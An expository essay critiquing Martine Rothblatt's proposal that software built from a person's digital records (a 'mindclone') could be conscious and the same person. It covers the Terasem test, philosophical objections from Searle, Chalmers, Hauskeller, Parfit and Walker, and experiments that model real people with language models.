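# Criticisms of Martine Rothblatt's mindclone and digital consciousness program

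## What Rothblatt proposes: mindfiles, mindware and mindclones

Martine Rothblatt is an American lawyer and entrepreneur who founded Sirius Satellite Radio in 1990 and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics in 1996. In essays, a journal paper and the 2014 book *Virtually Human*, she has argued since the late 2000s that software given a detailed enough digital record of a person could become a conscious continuation of that person, which she calls a mindclone. Between 2002 and 2004 she and her wife, Bina Rothblatt, set up Terasem, a group of three non-profit organisations that promote the idea. Terasem stores people's records free of charge, publishes journals on the subject and owns BINA48, a talking robot head that Hanson Robotics modelled on Bina.

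### From a record to a mind

A mindclone is built from a mindfile, a stored digital record of a person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. Almost anything digital can go into one. In the abstract of a 2010 talk, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Rothblatt listed diaries, videos, personality inventories, saved phone conversations, chats and exchanges with chatbots. She also thinks most people are building a mindfile without meaning to whenever they post, email or buy something online. In 2014 she told Hiscott, in *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones*, that computers already held more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences.

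Building a mindfile deliberately takes more work. Prisco, Novoa and colleagues (2025) give instructions in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, a Terasem periodical. Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and vice president of Terasem's religious arm, recommends a daily diary, annotated photographs, contributions from friends and family, and a long set of personality questionnaires by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. He prefers short clips of everyday moods and gestures to holiday footage. He estimates that a strong mindfile takes about five years at twenty minutes a day.

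Mindware is the future software that would turn a mindfile into a working mind. Rothblatt's 2009 essay *What is Mindware?* defines it as a kind of operating system that thinks and feels the way a human mind does, and that sets its parameters to match those it can infer from a mindfile. She compares mindware to a word processor and a mindfile to a document. Without a mindfile, mindware would think and feel as little as a newborn baby.

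In Rothblatt's essay, the mindware would first search the mindfile, including video, for words, phrases and signs of feeling, and use these to fit a general personality type. As an illustration, she takes the five traits that many psychologists use (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and scores each from −100 to +100. That gives 201 possible scores per trait and 201⁵, or about 328 billion, possible personalities, which she considers enough to fit anyone closely. The mindware would then add the person's particular mannerisms, recollections and feelings. She compares this to the work of a police sketch artist, who starts with a basic face shape and corrects it as witnesses add details.

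The mindware then works by lengthy trial and error, running thousands of mock conversations with draft versions of the mind and checking them against real conversations in the mindfile. It stops when the draft reaches what Rothblatt calls "Turing-equivalence" with the original person. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to credit a computer with thinking if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Mindware would also have to forget most things, as people do, with settings that follow the original person's pattern of remembering.

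Rothblatt illustrates the result with the word "apple", which a person's mind connects to a taste, various images, orchards and supermarket shelves. Some of these connections are pleasant and others are not. If a woman's mindfile contained a diary entry about picking apples with her father and a video of her pulling a face at a glass of cider, mindware would link "apple" to her father and the orchard with a positive value and to cider with a negative one, and give each link a probability. When asked about autumn, the finished program should mention the orchard about as readily as she would have. If nothing in the record showed whether she liked apple pie, the mindware would estimate the answer, partly from general information about people of her background.

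A mindclone results from running mindware on a mindfile. Rothblatt's *What Are Mindclones?* (2009) describes it as a software version of a person's mind that has all of that person's thoughts, recollections and feelings, and that experiences the world from whatever machine it runs on. Usually, the mindclone and the living original would coexist and constantly update a shared mindfile over a fast connection, so that each knows what the other has been doing. Rothblatt regards them as one person in two places.

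### A mind without a copied brain

Most discussion of "mind uploading" concerns a different procedure from Rothblatt's. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two routes: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. The second route, whole-brain emulation, copies the brain's wiring and tries to reproduce its activity in software. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording neural activity, reconstructing the brain's structure and building computational models from both.

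Rothblatt proposes recreating a mind from its output rather than from a copy of the brain. In her plan, mindware scans the things a person has said, written and done in front of a camera, and works backwards to something that would behave the same way. She argues that people tend to "way overestimate the importance of copying our brain structure to copying our minds". When readers of her 2009 essay *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* asked how this related to brain scanning, she answered that mindclones would come sooner and be easier to make. In her view, good enough databases, with software clever enough to mimic how people think and feel, would yield a functional equivalent of a human mind without matching the processing power of a whole brain.

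In *Virtually Human*, Rothblatt compares mindclones to aeroplanes. According to The Escapist's review of the book, *Would You Clone Your Mind to Live Forever?*, she argues that a mindclone can think without reproducing every aspect of a brain, just as an aeroplane can fly without replicating every aspect of a bird. The publisher's description blurs this point somewhat by describing cyberconsciousness, her word for consciousness in software, as "simulation of the human brain". Her essays make it clearer that she wants to reproduce what a mind does, using recorded behaviour as the evidence.

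A brain emulation would inherit whatever is in the brain's structure, including things nobody has noticed or understood, whereas a mindclone would inherit only what left a trace in the record, plus whatever the mindware supplied to fill the gaps. An argument for or against uploading that assumes a faithful copy of the brain may therefore need some adjustment before it applies to mindclones.

### The Terasem test

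Rothblatt treats the proposal as a hypothesis, and in 2012 she published a design for testing it, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The trial would take decades. Volunteers build their mindfiles and give consent. Terasem's consent procedure asks whether they would want to remain a virtual being or move into a new body if that ever became possible. Once candidate mindware exists, the experimenters run it on a volunteer's mindfile. A panel of psychologists interviews the resulting software over a year and compares its findings with the mindfile.

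The paper frames this as a standard statistical test with a null hypothesis, the default position that stands unless the evidence overturns it. The test is whether the consciousness that the psychologists attribute to the software is comparable to the consciousness they see in the person's own recorded interactions. Because the comparison is with the record, the person may have died long before the interviews begin.

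Rothblatt models the psychologists' role on their part in gender transition. She told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that to obtain legal documents as a woman she had to meet psychologists over a period of years while they judged whether she really was one. She expects "cyberpsychologists" to judge in a similar way whether software that purports to be conscious really is, or is "just a fancy puppet". An earlier version of the experiment took its figure of twenty-five hours from transgender medicine, where a protocol required that many hours of one-on-one sessions before surgery. Rothblatt said there was nothing magic about the figure. She argued to Hiscott that people can agree on whether consciousness is present even though it is subjective, much as a jury agrees on a verdict.

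The design has no blinding, so the psychologists know they are interviewing software. It also leaves some details unspecified, chiefly how close a match would count as success. Rothblatt, who runs a company that depends on clinical trials, told Knowledge at Wharton that the end point is the most important part of a trial.

In August 2011, about 500 people were taking part on each of Terasem's two mindfile websites, CyBeRev and LifeNaut. Terasem kept the sites separate mainly to avoid losing everything at once, and merged them in 2024. There appears to be no report that a panel of psychologists has ever met, and a panel would have had no mindclone to interview. In the 2025 journal issue by Prisco and colleagues, Novoa writes that no true mindware currently exists. He thinks one way to build it might be to combine ACT-R, a long-running academic model of the steps of human reasoning, with language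 models. These are the programs behind today's conversational AI, and they learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it.

### Forecasts and official approval

Rothblatt has always expected mindclones soon. In *Why Worry About This Sci-Fi Stuff Now?* she estimated that a home computer had 0.002 percent of the capability of a human mind. Computers would reach the level of a mindclone in sixteen years (2025, counting from 2009) if that capability doubled every year, in twenty-four years (2033) if it doubled every eighteen months, and in thirty-two years (2041) if it doubled every two years. She forecast the first, costly mindclones in ten to twenty years and a mass market in twenty to thirty.

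The arithmetic covers only processing power. For the mindware, Rothblatt relied on commercial demand. She told Hiscott that people like dealing with software that has a human personality, so there is "a huge market pull" to develop it.

*Virtually Human* changed the predicted dates slightly. Hiscott reported Rothblatt's own estimate as about twenty years, and the synopsis carried by the bookseller Powell's puts the first digital copies of people's identities "in the next decade or two", which from 2014 means between 2024 and 2034. The earlier date has passed. In October 2026, *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, an *MIT Technology Review* survey of ways to outlive the body, credited the idea of mindclones to Rothblatt's book, gave their goal as "conscious software avatars" and listed their status as "available in unconscious formats".

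The book also sets out how a society should admit mindclones. According to The Escapist, Rothblatt wants a government body to certify mindware, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, to ensure that it produces sound minds. Each new mindclone would then spend a year under the supervision of a cyberpsychologist, who would confirm that it and its biological original are the same mind. This would make the Terasem test a routine legal procedure. A mindclone that had grown far enough from its original could "divorce" and, after psychologists had examined it, gain recognition as an independent person. Rothblatt told Hiscott that this might happen as often as half the time if the relationship is anything like marriage.

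### The claims in dispute

Rothblatt's boldest claim is that a mindclone would be conscious. Philosophers call a system phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. A thermostat reacts to heat but presumably doesn't feel warmth. Rothblatt means consciousness in this sense, since she describes mindclones as feeling fear and pain and experiencing the world.

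Rothblatt relies on a form of functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of, so silicon could in principle do the job of neurons. In her fairly coarse-grained version, thoughts and emotions are patterns among symbols, and the same patterns can exist in a brain or a computer. A functionalist could accept that a neuron-by-neuron emulation would have a mind and still doubt that a program has one because it reproduces a person's associations and conversational habits. Rothblatt's argument therefore requires that mindware be able to recover the functions that matter from a mindfile.

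She also claims that the mindclone would be the same person as the original. This is separate from whether it would be conscious, since a conscious program could be a new person with someone else's memories. Rothblatt holds that a person is a mind, that a mind is a pattern, and that a pattern can exist in two places at once. She writes in *What Are Mindclones?* that if a body died and its mindclone survived, "you would not feel that you personally died".

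Both claims rest on the practical claim that a mindfile is enough to make a mindclone. Rothblatt writes in her 2010 abstract that reconstruction will be "in good enough shape to satisfy most everyone", with the mindware filling in what the diaries and videos leave out.

The publisher's page for *Virtually Human* describes an existing machine, BINA48, as "a nascent Mindclone" of Rothblatt's wife, Bina, that can converse and even have spontaneous thoughts derived from her mindfile.

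## Whether a mindclone would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person

Rothblatt begins her argument that mindclones would be conscious by complaining, in *What Is Cyberconsciousness?* (2009), that "consciousness" is a "suitcase word", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries many meanings at once. When people call a human being self-aware, she argues, they also assume that the person reasons, has feelings and cares about others, because humans generally do. Nobody knows whether self-aware software would have these other traits. A beginner can write a program that inspects and reports on itself, but very few people would call it conscious.

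In her 2012 paper on the Terasem experiment, Rothblatt sets aside the general question of what consciousness is. She argues that everyone agrees the original person is conscious, whatever the word means, so the psychologists need only ask whether the software is equivalent to that person. If it is, the software should also have whatever "consciousness" refers to in the person.

### From "equivalent" to "conscious"

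This spares Rothblatt from having to define consciousness, which is an advantage because definitions differ so much. The weak point is the word "equivalent", because the panel would meet the software only in interviews and could find at most that it talks and reacts as the person did. Two clocks can agree to the second for a year although one runs on a spring and the other on a battery, and someone who sees only the faces cannot tell them apart. Functionalists think consciousness is like keeping time, so anything that does the job has it, while sceptics think it may be more like the spring, which only one of the clocks has. Both expect the same interview transcripts, so the interviews cannot settle which is right. Many functionalists, too, would want to examine how the software works.

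Rothblatt concedes much of this in the 2012 paper, acknowledging that the experiment does not directly address consciousness and cannot prove that the software has it. She had claimed more in October 2009, when she proposed scoring consciousness as autonomy multiplied by empathy, with the human average set at 100. She thought that repeatedly matching the original's score would scientifically prove a mindclone conscious, at least to the extent that anyone can measure human consciousness.

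In *What Is Cyberconsciousness?*, Rothblatt defines consciousness by how far a being can think for itself and share others' feelings, as agreed by "a small group of experts", meaning at least three people certified in mental health or medical ethics. Taken literally, this makes the experts infallible, because their agreement is part of what consciousness is. Rothblatt doesn't seem to want that, because she admits that a jury, her usual comparison, can be wrong about a defendant's intent. But if the experts can be wrong too, she needs to give some reason to think they can detect consciousness. She expects that mapping individual neurons will one day settle such questions empirically, but mindware has no neurons to map.

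Her best answer is in *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person’s Mind?* (2011). She accepts that the original person can never know whether the mindclone feels the same things, and can only make a best guess from its conversation. But Rothblatt is in the same position with her wife and her mother. She cannot observe their love directly, but she doesn't doubt it because she knows them well enough to infer their inner states from what they say and do.

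Inferring feelings from what someone says seems right for other people, such as Rothblatt's mother, whom nobody adjusted to sound loving. It works poorly for mindware, which would correct itself until its answers matched the record. We should therefore expect a good match whether or not the software feels anything.

### Who sits on the panel

The 2012 paper would bar from the panel any psychologist who denies that machines can be conscious. One sensible reason is that someone certain that no software could be conscious will return the same verdict whatever happens during the year of interviews. Courts dismiss jurors who have already made up their minds for a similar reason.

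The drawback is that everyone left on the panel already accepts that the right sort of software could be conscious, which is much of what the critics dispute. A favourable verdict from such a panel would mostly show that the imitation was good. Without blinding, the members' prior beliefs could also bias the result in either direction.

Rothblatt may not need to exclude sceptics from the panel. A psychologist who thinks machine consciousness is impossible can still judge whether a program has a particular woman's sense of humour and reacts to bad news as she did. If Rothblatt wants to test only equivalence, she could ask both sceptics and believers to judge it. She needs to screen the panel only if its members will also judge whether the program is conscious.

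### Why there would be any experience

The obstacle is what philosophers call the hard problem of consciousness. In *Virtual Immortality*, Kuhn quotes Chalmers, who named the problem: "Why does it feel like something inside?" Explaining how a brain or a program sorts colours and produces the word "red" does not explain why seeing red should feel like anything.

In her August 2009 essay *Can Consciousness Be Created in Software?*, Rothblatt argued that the redness of red is part of an overall impression, which comes from the immense number of connections a brain has built up around red things. She reasoned that a brain's 100 billion neurons, with up to 10,000 connections each, allow every person to have a unique experience, and that software could reproduce the connections with weighted links.

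One of the few direct replies to Rothblatt appeared on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities in 2009. The blogger argued that her account explains, at most, why one person's red might differ from another's. A large number of connections does not explain why there is something it is like to see red at all, which is the hard problem. The blogger also doubted that different wiring must mean different experience. A sentence stays the same in another font or modelled in clay, so different sets of connections might support the same experience of blue in different people.

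That last remark helps Rothblatt a little, since it suggests that software might support the same experience as a brain. Her own account helps her less. If the character of an experience lies in a person's idiosyncratic connections, then a mindclone whose connections mindware inferred from diaries and videos would presumably have somewhat different experiences from the original, if it had any.

### Searle, Edelman and Hauskeller

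The best-known argument against conscious software is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in. His answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shape. Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Mindware is a program, so if Searle is right, running it would not be enough to produce understanding, however well it imitated someone.

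The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman argued on biological grounds that the brain is not a computer, because it runs no program, no two brains have the same wiring, and the world does not arrive as labelled input. In his theory, consciousness depends on dense two-way signalling between regions of the brain. Edelman did not rule out a conscious artefact, but he expected it to need something like that organisation, and nothing in a mindfile would supply it. *Kirkus Reviews* noted that in *Virtually Human* Rothblatt shows "very little patience" with the warning that the brain is not a computer. Her obvious response is her comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. But engineers understand lift and can measure it, whereas nobody yet knows which features of the brain are necessary for consciousness.

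The philosopher Michael Hauskeller is more cautious than either. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, which appeared in the same journal and year as Rothblatt's paper but does not discuss her, Hauskeller (2012) argues that there is no evidence that even a perfect emulation of a brain would have experiences. He also does not think that thought experiments can show that it wouldn't. In one of these, by the philosopher Ned Block, the population of China simulates a brain by passing signals according to rules. The idea that this would create a mind sounds absurd, but nobody has tried it. Hauskeller calls the question empirical, meaning that we would have to build the emulation and see what happens. But it is hard to say what observation would answer the question, because an emulation with no experiences would behave just like one that had them.

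He adds that an emulation might have experiences that differ from the original's. Just as two artworks can look exactly alike but be about different things, two brains with the same functional organisation might, for all anyone knows, produce different experiences.

Chalmers offers a serious argument that consciousness does not require biology. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so her behaviour never changes. Her experience either vanishes suddenly at some chip, fades while she sincerely insists that everything looks normal, or stays. Chalmers finds the last of these the most plausible. But the argument requires each chip to do exactly what its neuron did. Mindware copies no neurons, so someone could accept every step and remain unconvinced that a mindclone would be conscious.

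Language models have since made it a practical question whether fluent talk of feelings is evidence of experience. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that such talk is poor evidence in their case, because they learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have feelings, and so would probably talk this way whether or not they felt anything. The problem would be worse for a mindclone, since its makers would fit it to the way one person talks about her inner life.

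Some researchers take what the models say seriously. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), prompted several companies' models to attend to their own processing, and the models then often claimed to have experiences. In one model, the researchers turned down internal features associated with deception and role-play. This should have made the claims rarer if they were an act, but it made them more common. The researchers do not say that this proves consciousness, and the change may also have undone some of the training that teaches models to deny having feelings. Still, they examined the model's internal workings as well as its words, which the Terasem panel would not do.

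### The proof that a mindclone is you

Even if a mindclone were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Rothblatt argued that it would be in an October 2009 essay for IEET. Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the key memories and characteristic thought patterns that define it, and *c* a mindclone in which mindware has recreated them. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*, so the mindclone is the person.

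Rothblatt calls this the associative law of mathematics, but it is transitivity. The associative law concerns brackets, as in (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*). The wrong name doesn't affect the argument, since identity is transitive.

Rothblatt's argument uses equals signs where she has claimed only likeness. She distinguishes the thought patterns in the brain from those in the mindclone and says that one set is "no different than" the other. This is qualitative identity, like that of two copies of the same book. Her conclusion requires numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are. To get from qualitative to numerical identity, she needs the further premise that anything with all of a person's memories and thought patterns is that person, which is what she set out to prove.

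Hauskeller draws the same distinction for uploads in general. A mind might think, feel and remember exactly as he does, he writes, "except that it happens not to be me". John Danaher, discussing Hauskeller's paper in *Can we upload our minds?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2013), found the same gap in the usual argument from functionalism. Functionalism might show that engineers can recreate a mind in a computer, but it would not follow that they had preserved a particular person, just as two prints of a photograph are not a single print.

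Duplication makes the difference clearer. Suppose a woman dies and her family runs the same mindware with her mindfile on two machines. By Rothblatt's proof each mindclone is the woman, and so, by transitivity again, they are each other. Then only one learns Portuguese, and years later someone deletes one of them while the other continues to run. If they are one person, she both speaks Portuguese and doesn't, and has both survived and been deleted. A constantly shared mindfile, which Rothblatt expects most people to have, would keep the two more alike, but only while they stayed in contact.

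Rothblatt anticipated the objection that nobody can be in two places at once. In the IEET essay, she attributes it to inexperience. A mind has only ever had one location, so people assume that it can have only one, much as they once assumed that the speed of light depends on the speed of its source. But physicists could check Einstein's claim by measurement. Rothblatt instead relies on trained psychologists to attest to a continuity of identity, and they can observe only how alike the two minds are.

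Rothblatt offered another reply in a 2010 essay, *Why Should We Give Human Rights to Mindclones?*, drawing on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. She argued that each person already exists in countless versions over time, since nobody is exactly the same as yesterday, and that there is no fundamental reason why two versions can't exist in different places. Yesterday's self and today's, however, never exist at the same time. One person can be asleep at midnight and awake at noon without contradiction, but if a woman is asleep while her mindclone is awake, it is natural to count two people.

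### Yiddish books and their readers

Rothblatt's favourite illustration is the rescue of Yiddish literature. In the late twentieth century, Aaron Lansky and a few friends collected over a million Yiddish books that people were throwing away as the last native speakers died. The cheap paper was disintegrating, so Lansky had the collection digitised, and readers could then order new printed copies. In the IEET essay, Rothblatt writes that these were not the old volumes but that this did not matter, because "the Yiddish soul" was the same. She adds that the literature would still be alive if only 98 percent of it had been digitised.

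Hauskeller considers the same kind of comparison, using James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and accepts much of it. Two editions may differ in cover, paper and type and still contain the same novel, which would survive the loss of either. But he says the comparison leaves out the reader. In his view, a novel exists only when somebody reads it, and two people reading the same page at the same moment remain two people. He thinks a mind likewise needs a self whose mind it is, and that copying the contents does not copy the self.

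His notion of a self is rather mysterious, and Rothblatt could fairly ask what it is beyond memories and thought patterns. But the objection doesn't need much theory of the self. Lansky saved Yiddish literature for readers, and the books themselves had nothing to lose, whereas a dying person does. She may reasonably want to know whether she will survive as her mindclone.

### Identity by degree

Rothblatt's main defence is that critics have the wrong idea of identity. In the IEET essay, she describes identity as a "fuzzy cloud" that covers every place where a person's mannerisms, memories, feelings and values are found. It can be in several places at once and more complete in some than in others. She argues that people already treat identity this way. An adult has forgotten most of her teenage years and changed many of her opinions, yet everyone accepts that she is the same person, and most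 people still do even in cases of amnesia. By the same reasoning, she holds that a mindclone need not match its original perfectly.

This deals well with the complaint that no copy is ever exact, but it also breaks Rothblatt's proof. Suppose that a person has 100 traits, and that two minds are the same person when they share at least 90 of them. A first mindclone gets 8 traits wrong, so it shares 92 with the original and counts as the same person. A second mindclone, copied from the first, gets a different 8 wrong. It shares 92 with the first mindclone and counts as the same person as that one, but it shares only 84 with the original, so it is not the same person as the original. If the threshold were lowered to 80, the same problem would arise with a third copy made in the same way, which would share 76.

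So the original is the same person as the first mindclone, and the first is the same person as the second, but the original is not the same person as the second. Identity by degree is not transitive, and the 2009 proof depended entirely on transitivity. The numbers are the same for two mindclones made separately from one original, if they get different traits wrong. Each shares 92 traits with her but only 84 with the other mindclone.

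The usual way to restore transitivity is to define identity by overlapping chains of connection. A woman of eighty may share little with herself at ten, but the years in between connect the two. Rothblatt says something close to this when she calls identity "a property of continuity". But such chains also link two mindclones of the same person through their original, no matter how far they have drifted apart, so the two could never become different people. Rothblatt believes they could. She writes in the 2010 essay that as versions diverge from the shared pattern they are "not the same person anymore", and *Virtually Human* provides for divorce.

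Hauskeller would say that the phrase "the same person" conflates having the same character with being the same self. When people say that a friend whose character has changed is not the same person, they don't mean that the friend has died and been replaced. In his view, a person could lose every familiar trait and still be the same self, or a different self could take over with every trait intact. Counting traits would then be the wrong way to determine whether the self is the same.

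Rothblatt could also drop the claim that a mindclone would be the same person as the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological connection, not identity, is what matters in survival. This connection can come in degrees and can hold between one person and several successors. The fuzzy cloud fits this view much better than it fits the proof. Parfit's view would let Rothblatt say that having a mindclone is about as good as surviving, which many people might find attractive, though it is less than she promises.

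### The type and the individual

The philosopher Mark Walker offers a friendlier compromise in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), a general argument about copying minds. He relies on Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A printed page may contain the word "the" about twenty times, and these are twenty tokens of a single type, the English word "the". Similarly, *Hamlet* survives in every copy even though Shakespeare's manuscript is long gone. Walker thinks that a person is also both a type and a token. Uploading preserves the type but not the individual whose brain was scanned, and a thousand uploads would be a thousand tokens of that type.

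Walker argues that preserving the type may be worthwhile anyway. He asked people to imagine that they would have a stroke within twelve hours that would destroy many of their memories and much of their intelligence. Aliens could make a perfect replica of them that would not have the stroke, but only one of the two bodies could survive. Most preferred that the replica survive. He thinks they would be sorry to lose the original body, but that the replica would keep more of what they valued in themselves.

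This is probably the most Rothblatt can hope for from the book analogy, and it depends on Walker's assumptions that computers can be conscious and that a scan has captured everything important in the brain. A mindclone built from a patchy record might be closer to an adaptation of *Hamlet* than to another copy. Walker also holds that while the original is still alive, she has the better claim to be the person, since she is the same token as well as the same type. In Rothblatt's usual case, a living woman and her mindclone would then be two individuals. When the woman died, Rothblatt's assurance that "you would not feel that you personally died" would be true only of the mindclone.

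Rothblatt and Terasem have sometimes described mindclones in terms that fit Walker's view better than the fuzzy cloud view. In *Virtually Human*, as quoted by The Daily Dot, a mindclone knows itself to be "a software analog of a biological person's mind", and an analogue of something is normally a different thing. Terasem's consent form for LifeNaut calls the results "independent persons". This wording may reflect legal caution, since a future mindclone would need some legal standing to hold rights after the original's death. But on a plain reading, a volunteer who signs the form consents to the creation of another person.

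## Whether a mindfile records enough of a person

Someone could accept everything Rothblatt says about consciousness and identity and still doubt that diaries, videos and questionnaires contain enough to rebuild a mind. Mindware can only work from what the mindfile holds and from general knowledge about people.

### What goes in and what stays out

Terasem's volunteers upload text, photographs and video, rank and rate things, and take personality tests. Bainbridge's questionnaires alone contain more than 100,000 statements to rate. At ten seconds each, they would take about 280 hours, which is more than two years at the twenty minutes a day that Novoa recommends. Novoa's five-year programme comes to about 600 hours, out of the roughly 29,000 hours a person is awake in that time.

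Rothblatt estimated to Hiscott that computers already held more than half of a typical American's memories and daily experiences, but the missing part differs systematically from what is recorded. People photograph birthdays but rarely arguments. A diarist writes down what struck her that evening and may never mention years of older memories. Video can show how a woman rides a bicycle without capturing her learned sense of balance. Thoughts she kept to herself leave no direct trace.

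People also edit what they record about themselves. In the 2025 Terasem journal issue by Prisco and colleagues, Novoa describes social media data as "often idealized". He worries that leaving out painful experiences might distort the reconstructed personality, while including them may expose sensitive details. He lets each volunteer decide whether to include them.

Bainbridge, writing in the same issue, tried making chatbots of his dead relatives. He gave ChatGPT chapters of his great-grandmother Lucy's autobiography and asked "her" what had broken a borrowed lamp in Beirut. The chatbot couldn't answer, although the chapters describe how her son and a playmate sent a ball through the window. The software had reduced the text to a set of questions and answers that left out the lamp, a problem that better software could fix.

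Bainbridge's experiment with Lucy's husband, a minister, shows a harder problem. He uploaded a long poem about weddings that the minister had published in 1874, and asked the chatbot, in the minister's role, how his own marriage would develop. It predicted that the marriage would "grow stronger and more fulfilling over the years", but the couple were separated for the last two decades of his life. The minister might well have said the same in 1874, so the imitation may have been accurate for that date. But a published poem mostly shows what a clergyman thought it proper to say about marriage, and no software could reconstruct from it the man he later became.

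### Counting traits

Rothblatt argues that a mindfile can record enough of a person because people are simpler than they look. Psychologists describe personality with a few traits, and the set of emotions is finite. People also forget most of what happens to them, so their memories may take up only a few gigabytes.

In her view, individuality comes from the way these elements combine. If there are *n* possible traits and each person has *m* of them, the number of combinations is *n*!/(*m*!(*n*−*m*)!), where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Choosing 2 traits from 5 gives 10 combinations. Choosing 10 from 100 gives about 17 trillion, roughly two thousand for every person alive. Everyone could therefore have a different combination, even with a fairly short list of traits.

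The arithmetic is right, but it measures how easily we could tell people apart. If 33 yes-or-no questions had independent answers and each split the population evenly, there would be 2³³ possible sets of answers, about 8.6 billion, which is enough to give everyone alive a separate label. (Some people would share a label by chance, and about seventy questions would make even one such coincidence unlikely.) Yet nobody could rebuild a woman from her 33 answers. We might learn from them that she likes dogs and hates flying, but not what she would say to her sister at their father's funeral.

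Rothblatt could fairly reply that a mindfile contains far more than 33 answers. But her case would then depend on whether the mindfile contains the right things, which the number of combinations doesn't show. The other figures have the same weakness. Knowing that English uses only twenty-six letters doesn't help anyone reconstruct a lost novel. A few gigabytes of memories would fit on a phone, but so would a few gigabytes of holiday video, and we can't tell from a file's size which it contains.

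### An algorithm for forgetting

Rothblatt addresses the objection that nobody could ever record enough of a person, citing Jim Gemmell and colleagues, Microsoft researchers who built MyLifeBits to store a lifetime's documents, photographs and phone calls. Her fullest reply is in *How Can a Mindclone Be an Exact Copy of a Person’s Mind?*, where she answers the title question with "It can't be" but doesn't think it needs to be. She regards identity as a matter of degree, so she thinks a mindclone needs only the person's core memories and a similar pattern of forgetting. Core memories are those that lasted because of the emotions around them or because the person worked at them repeatedly.

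Mindware would infer the pattern of forgetting from the mindfile by comparing the details a person shows signs of remembering with databases of the details she could have remembered. In Rothblatt's example, if a woman's recorded conversations cover last week's sports scores in detail but last month's only sketchily, the mindware can draw a curve for how quickly she forgets scores. It draws a slower curve for a subject she recalls better and applies that curve to subjects of similar emotional importance to her. It then adjusts for events that were especially emotional or often repeated. A mindclone that finds itself remembering too much or too little could have a cyberpsychologist adjust the settings.

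This is an ingenious idea, but it treats what people talk about as a guide to what they remember. Last month's scores may be missing from the conversations because nobody wants to discuss them. A more serious case is the old soldier who thinks about the war every day but never mentions it, so his mindfile would suggest that he has forgotten it. Rothblatt should have anticipated this problem, since she opens her essay with a line from Freud that memory is "typically repressed or displaced".

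She supports the idea that people forget quickly by citing the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found that people lose more than half of new information within an hour and keep about a fifth after a few days. Ebbinghaus tested this by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, so his results are a poor guide to how long people remember personal events such as a divorce. Forgotten events can also continue to affect people. A man may have no memory of the dog that bit him when he was three and still cross the road to avoid dogs. To reproduce him, mindware would need to find evidence of that fear in the record or guess that he has it.

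### Marking the copy against the record

The Terasem test would not catch such omissions because, as Rothblatt admits in the 2012 paper, the psychologists would compare the software with the mindfile and not with the living person. Suppose a woman loses her faith but keeps going to church for her family's sake, and never mentions it in a diary that she expects her children to read. The mindware would produce a mindclone that still believes, and the psychologists, after reading the diary and interviewing the mindclone, would report an excellent match.

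In her 2011 essay, Rothblatt argues in defence that the core memories will be the same because they "will be recorded in our mindfile". This assumes the point in dispute, and it is least convincing for emotional memories, which include many things people hide. Her comparison with inferring the feelings of her wife and mother doesn't help the panel either, because she adds that such inferences work only between people who are very close. Neither woman has ever shocked her, but others who said they loved her have astonished her. The psychologists on the panel would know the original only through her mindfile, so they would be in a worse position than those acquaintances.

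A better test would withhold part of the mindfile from the mindware and check whether the mindclone could predict it. This still wouldn't reveal what the person had left out of the record. To find that out, someone has to ask the person new questions, and researchers have begun to do this with language models.

### Replicas of real people

An early attempt used the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had left an unusually large written record. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained the language model GPT-3 further on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and took four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly. The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose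 correctly 51 percent of the time, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The researchers had expected the experts to do much better, but did not conclude that they had recreated Dennett. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reported that the experiment was not a Turing test and was not meant to produce a sentient machine philosopher. It also covered only the thinking that Dennett had published over his career. A newer model might well fool the experts completely, but we would still not know whether it could talk like Dennett about his childhood.

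Most people haven't published many books, so later experiments with ordinary volunteers are closer to Terasem's situation. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personalities, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, which took each of them nearly two and a half hours. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave each person's answers to a language model and told it to respond as that person. Of the original volunteers, 1,784 came back for 19 new studies, in which they and their "digital twins" answered the same questions, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

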